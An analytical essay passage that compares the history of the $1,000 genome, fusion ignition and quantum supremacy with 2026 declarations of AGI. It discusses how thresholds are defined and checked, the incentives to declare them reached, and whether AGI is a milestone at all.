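No one quoted so far compares the $1,000 genome with AGI. The closest comparison is in AI Snake Oil's May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, where Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could be certain they had succeeded because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the bomb affected the war almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to have such a clear moment of success or such an immediate effect. The $1,000 genome had neither, so it is a more useful comparison for AGI than the bomb is.

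The next table uses the six things that a declaration has to fix before anyone can check it.

| Element | Illumina, January 2014 | AGI declarations, September 2026 | Are they alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Dollars per human genome | Brockman and Huang named none; Forrester used its own definition | No |
| What is counted | Reagents, depreciation, preparation and labor, but no overhead | The model plus a harness; seldom the cost of running it | Yes |
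| Minimum quality | 30x coverage, aligned to a reference | No required success rate | Partly |
| Operating conditions | Ten machines, always busy, human DNA only | The developer's preferred settings | Yes |
| Who judges | Illumina, with NHGRI's figures as a check | The declarer, with several outside testers as a check | Partly |
| What follows | Orders for machines | Publicity | Mostly |

The clearest similarity is that each company chose a way of measuring its result that it could defend and that also helped its case. Illumina counted more costs than its industry usually did, but left out overhead. OpenAI used a harness that gave Astra something like the memory human players have, which raised its best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Neither choice was dishonest, but someone who read only the headline would not have known that the company had made one.

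Operating conditions were favorable in both cases, though OpenAI's were more ordinary. A laboratory had to spend $10 million and sequence 18,000 people a year to get Illumina's price, while OpenAI sells its models with the relevant features switched on. Sycamore's sampling problem has no obvious use, and LaRose describes such problems as designed around what quantum computers are good at. ARC Prize designed the ARC-AGI-3 games to expose the weaknesses of AI, so the same criticism doesn't apply to OpenAI's use of them. But OpenAI chose which results to put in its launch post, and it left out GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work.

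Everyone who declared a threshold reached also had something to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI companies would have "enormous incentives" to call some system AGI, because their valuations may partly depend on having promised it. Government laboratories can gain too. A former official told Physics Today that NIF began as a lifeline for Lawrence Livermore, whose future was in doubt after the Cold War.

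Critics can have interests too. IBM was competing with Google in quantum computing, and it had built the supercomputer that Google said would need 10,000 years to do the task. IBM's own estimate of 2.5 days remained untested, but it was right that 10,000 years was far too long and that better methods would shorten the time further. A speaker's interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is correct.

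In both cases, the product differed from the one first promised in a similar way. NHGRI had asked for genomes assembled from scratch, but Illumina's customers got reads to align to a reference genome that someone else had already paid for. In AI, tools and notes play much the same role as the reference genome. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future model that is mediocre at chess by itself but downloads a chess engine when asked to play and beats everyone.

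Most users won't mind such help, just as most geneticists didn't mind using a reference genome. But a reference is less helpful where a person's DNA differs a lot from it, because short reads align badly there. Similarly, a model may learn to use a new software library if given good enough documentation, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this doesn't change the model, so the next user has to supply the same help again.

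### Can abilities be added up like dollars?

The costs of sequencing a genome are all measured in dollars, so nobody has to decide how to weigh electricity against reagents when adding them up. Abilities have no common unit. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could understand Shakespeare, grease a car, joke, fight and get by in office politics, according to Scientific American. He didn't say how much skill at one of these would make up for weakness at another.

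Anyone who combines several abilities into one score has to choose weights, and the weights can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and a system scores 90 at reasoning and 50 at learning from experience. It passes with a total of 70 if the two abilities count equally, but fails with 60 if learning counts three times as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten domains the same weight, which is simple but no easier to justify than many other choices.

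Like AI capability, genome quality has several dimensions, including coverage, accuracy, completeness and phase, and a price means little until someone fixes them. This is why NHGRI and the X Prize wrote such different definitions. But the industry settled on 30x coverage by custom, and anyone who prefers 50x can quickly work out the new cost from NHGRI's price per megabase. Someone who thinks skill at office politics should count toward AGI can't recalculate Astra's score, because nobody has measured that skill in Astra.

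OpenAI's charter comes closest to a common unit because it defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", which lets the labor market determine how much each task counts. Narayanan and Kapoor think this definition could be very useful, since a system that met it would certainly matter. But they object that it describes the state of the world rather than the AI. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Laboratory tests can't determine that, so a company can't know on launch day whether its model meets the definition. Economists might be able to judge some years later, and NHGRI took roughly that long to confirm the $1,000 genome.

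### Does everyone's threshold get crossed in the end?

Many definitions of a genome's cost are nested. Illumina's includes everything in a reagent-only cost, and a definition that adds overhead includes everything in Illumina's. For a single laboratory at a single time, the narrower cost can never be higher than the wider one. So if all the costs keep falling, they must pass $1,000 in order, starting with the narrowest. If a laboratory's cost with overhead is below $1,000, its reagent cost must be too.

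The genome differs from AI in this respect, with two qualifications. A consumer price doesn't belong in the series of costs, because a company can sell below cost. Costs can also stall or rise, as NHGRI's average did in 2017.

A few AI definitions are nested as well. A system that reaches level 2 on DeepMind's scale, which requires matching skilled adults, has also reached level 1. But most definitions are based on different ideas of intelligence. Astra plays unfamiliar games better than most people but can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, while a household robot might make excellent coffee but play the games badly. Knowing that an AI has passed one of these tests therefore helps very little in predicting which it will pass next.

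If AI keeps improving at everything, it will eventually pass every fixed test, and disputes over which it passed first may then matter little. But many definitions of AGI are not fixed, because they compare machines with people, and Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target". When machines take over a task, it becomes cheaper and people move to other work. The set of tasks that make up "most economically valuable work" therefore changes as AI improves, and could keep shifting toward work that AI can't yet do.

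In this respect AGI is more like quantum supremacy than like the genome. LaRose also uses the phrase "moving target", and points out that the advantage on a given problem can pass back and forth between quantum and ordinary computers. Google claimed supremacy in 2019, and less than five years later someone beat its Sycamore processor at the same task. The genome's price can't be overturned this way, because it isn't measured against a competitor. But people improve much more slowly than simulation software, so an AI that clearly outperforms them at a particular task will probably stay ahead, even if people turn to something else.

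### Who can check?

NHGRI's cost curve let anyone compare Illumina's claim with what large centers were spending. Fusion has a similar reference in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, which compares experiments from many laboratories against the same physical criteria. The 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, also corrects its own terminology. Researchers usually take the Lawson criterion to mean ignition, but Lawson was describing a useful reactor, for which he wanted an energy gain of 2.

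AI has no single record like NHGRI's sequencing cost data, but it has more outside testers than sequencing had, and their results appear sooner. ARC Prize published its own detailed results for Astra, whereas Illumina's customers waited more than a year for NHGRI's figures to reflect the new machines. NHGRI wasn't neutral either, since it paid for the work it was measuring.

The comparison is weaker on continuity of measurement. A megabase was the same thing in 2001 and 2022, so one cost curve could cover two decades, although NHGRI had to change the sequencing coverage it used. AI tests have to be replaced as models improve. ARC Prize is on its third set of puzzles in seven years because models learned to solve the earlier ones. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one index, but it then has to decide how to join old tests to new ones.

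The comparison is also weak on access to data. NHGRI could ask the centers for their accounts because it funded them, but METR sees a developer's internal data only when the developer allows it. Readers may see even less. For example, the forecasts behind Anthropic's November 10 declaration remain unpublished.

The quantum case shows how much openness can achieve without an official record. Google released the exact circuits it had run and the samples it got, and LaRose credits this with greatly speeding up the work that eventually overturned Google's claim. An AI developer could similarly publish every attempt, including the failures, for a claim about games or mathematics, but it would have good reason to refuse for a claim about weapons.

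Buyers can also check a company's claim. A genome center knew how much it had paid for reagents and how many genomes it had read, so it could tell whether Illumina's price was real. Checking is even easier for AI customers in one way, because anyone can try Astra for far less than $10 million. Brockman acknowledged this when he left users to decide whether Astra was AGI.

But the users are checking different things. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people disagree about whether a model is AGI because each has a different kind of work in mind, and the gap between a capable model and a useful product varies enormously by field. A programmer and a nurse could both test Astra carefully and reach opposite conclusions, whereas two genome centers with the same machines and workload would have arrived at nearly the same price.

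### Who would rather declare late?

Illumina wanted to announce as soon as it could, and so did the companies behind the AGI declarations. Companies usually have the opposite incentive with safety thresholds, because crossing one brings burdens. The comparison seems to fail completely here.

Some people in sequencing did have a reason to wait, however. A grant program loses its purpose when it meets its goal, and NHGRI was still paying for research toward a $1,000 genome in 2014. When Jeffery Schloss said that year that the goal had "not been completely met", he was probably right by the original definition, but he also headed the program. Fusion is a better example. Lawrence Livermore could have announced ignition in 2021 based on the Lawson criterion. It waited 16 months, most likely because the Academies' definition was well known and the laboratory would have looked foolish ignoring it.

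Safety thresholds don't always delay a declaration either. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research based on what it expected, before its existing models had demonstrated that acceleration. So in both sequencing and AI, whether there is an incentive to declare early or late depends on the consequences of declaring and on who is watching.

A late declaration about AI could do harm that has no parallel in sequencing. If a developer decides too late that its model can help people make weapons, someone may already have used it for that, whereas a failure by NHGRI to confirm the $1,000 genome would have changed only a few newspaper articles. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this confuses capability with power, which depends on what people allow a system to do. They argue that companies can keep a very capable AI from acting without supervision and will have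 commercial reasons to do so. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of an AI acting on its own, but a poor one to the weapons threshold, because the person asking the questions can already act and needs only the capability from the model.

### Does disagreement mean that AGI is near?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has argued that disagreement about a vague destination grows as people approach it, even when the destination is real. An earlier post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, makes the same argument using a trip to New York. Travelers who live far away easily agree to go, but as they get closer, they have to settle whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which show to see. On this view, the dispute over whether Astra is AGI is a sign that AI is close to AGI or has just reached it.

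The genome's history fits the pattern well. In 2004, when a draft genome cost at least $10 million, nobody argued about whether to count electricity, because the total was far above $1,000 either way. Complaints about costs that vendors left out were common by 2010 and peaked in 2014. Once companies were selling genomes to the public for $600, the industry started to argue about $100 instead.

Suppose the strictest definition gives a cost r times as high as the loosest. People can disagree about whether the $1,000 genome has arrived only after the loosest cost falls below $1,000 and before the strictest one does. If r stays the same, the cost has to halve log₂(r) times during that period. In January 2014, NHGRI's figure was about four times Illumina's, so it had to halve twice, which took five years. During those years, a dispute showed that the cost was within a factor of about four of the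 goal.

Fusion also saw little dispute until results came close to the threshold. When NIF missed its first deadline for ignition in 2012, its yields were far too low under any definition. The debate came in 2021, when one shot satisfied the Lawson criterion but reached only 70% of the other target, fusion energy equal to the laser energy. Forecasts were much less reliable. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls, who began its work on laser fusion in the 1960s, had predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. Ignition ultimately took about 2 million joules.

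A commenter on *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* pointed out a weakness in its argument by comparing AGI with the Second Coming. Christians might disagree about whether a particular event was the Second Coming, but their disagreement would not make the Second Coming more likely. The commenter thought both ideas were too poorly defined from the start for anyone to assign them a probability.

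That goes too far, because NHGRI's target was poorly specified too. NHGRI never specified which expenses counted, yet people still got steadily closer to the target. They could do so because every version of it was an amount of money, so progress toward one was usually progress toward the rest. Irving's argument works only if something similar is true of the different definitions of AGI.

Some of the dispute over Astra is of this kind. People who argue about whether its score on the games should be 62.7% or 99.9%, or whether it must succeed half the time or nine times in ten, agree on what counts as progress and disagree about the last part of it. Those arguments would have been pointless about a model from 2020, so they suggest that something is close. But critics who say that a real general intelligence needs a body, or must learn without reading the whole internet, could have said the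 same at any time in the past 50 years, so their disagreement is not evidence of how close it is.

Being close to one definition also doesn't mean being close to the others. In the 2026 Heidelberg study, 12 years after Illumina's announcement, a complete hospital test still cost well over $1,000. As reagents get cheaper, the other expenses make up more of the total, so r grows and the dispute between the loosest and strictest definitions lasts longer. AI could follow the same course, with some definitions met this year and others unmet for a decade or more.

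### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI has a destination in this sense. They wrote their essay after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and the economist Tyler Cowen and others called it AGI. If AGI were as momentous as people expect, they ask, shouldn't its arrival be obvious? They conclude that AGI marks no sudden change in AI's capabilities or effects, and that a company's declaration of AGI would have "no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers, or safety".

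Their main reason is that new technology takes decades to spread. Electricity and computers changed the economy only after people had built products around them, trained workers and reorganized companies. None of that happens immediately when an AI model passes a test.

They also think every type of definition fails. Definitions based on AI's effects can be applied only after those effects appear. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to test, because researchers can't easily observe whether it understands anything. Definitions based on behavior usually rely on test scores, which encourages companies to improve the scores without making the system more useful. Life Technologies did something similar with its $1,000 price when it called 20x coverage a whole genome.

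NHGRI's record supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the lack of a sudden change at the threshold. The cost rose for a while after Illumina announced the $1,000 genome in January 2014. The biggest drop of those years came in mid-2015, 18 months after the announcement and three and a half years before the official average fell below $1,000 in February 2019. If crossing $1,000 had mattered in itself, the cost curve or the centers' output should have changed around the announcement or the official crossing.

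Whole-genome sequencing has also spread slowly. Hospitals in 2026 were still working out what the tests cost and how to fit them into routine cancer care.

The history of the $1,000 genome suggests that a threshold can be useful without having a sudden effect. The goal did most of its good before anyone reached it. It gave NHGRI something to fund for ten years, and the grants helped produce nearly all the newer sequencing technologies on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI could serve the same purpose, because a government trying to build it would have "no way to know when the goal has been reached". NHGRI's goal was also vague, in its case about costs, but engineers could still tell whether a new machine was a step toward it, whereas they would have to choose a definition of AGI before they could judge progress toward it.

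The claim that a declaration has no consequences was not quite true when it was made in May 2025, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still tied valuable rights to the arrival of AGI. The claim became more accurate in April 2026, when the companies removed that clause. The September 2026 declarations by Brockman and Huang supported it, since they made headlines but did not require any business or regulator to do anything differently.

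Narayanan and Kapoor make an important exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They accept that they could be wrong about it and that its effects might be sudden. They want early warning systems for it, and point out that definitions of AGI don't detect it, since a system could meet one without being able to improve itself, or improve itself without meeting one. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is an attempt at such a warning. The comparison with sequencing doesn't help in judging it, because cheaper genomes were useful to doctors and biologists but did very little to help engineers build the next sequencer, so the fall in price didn't speed itself up.
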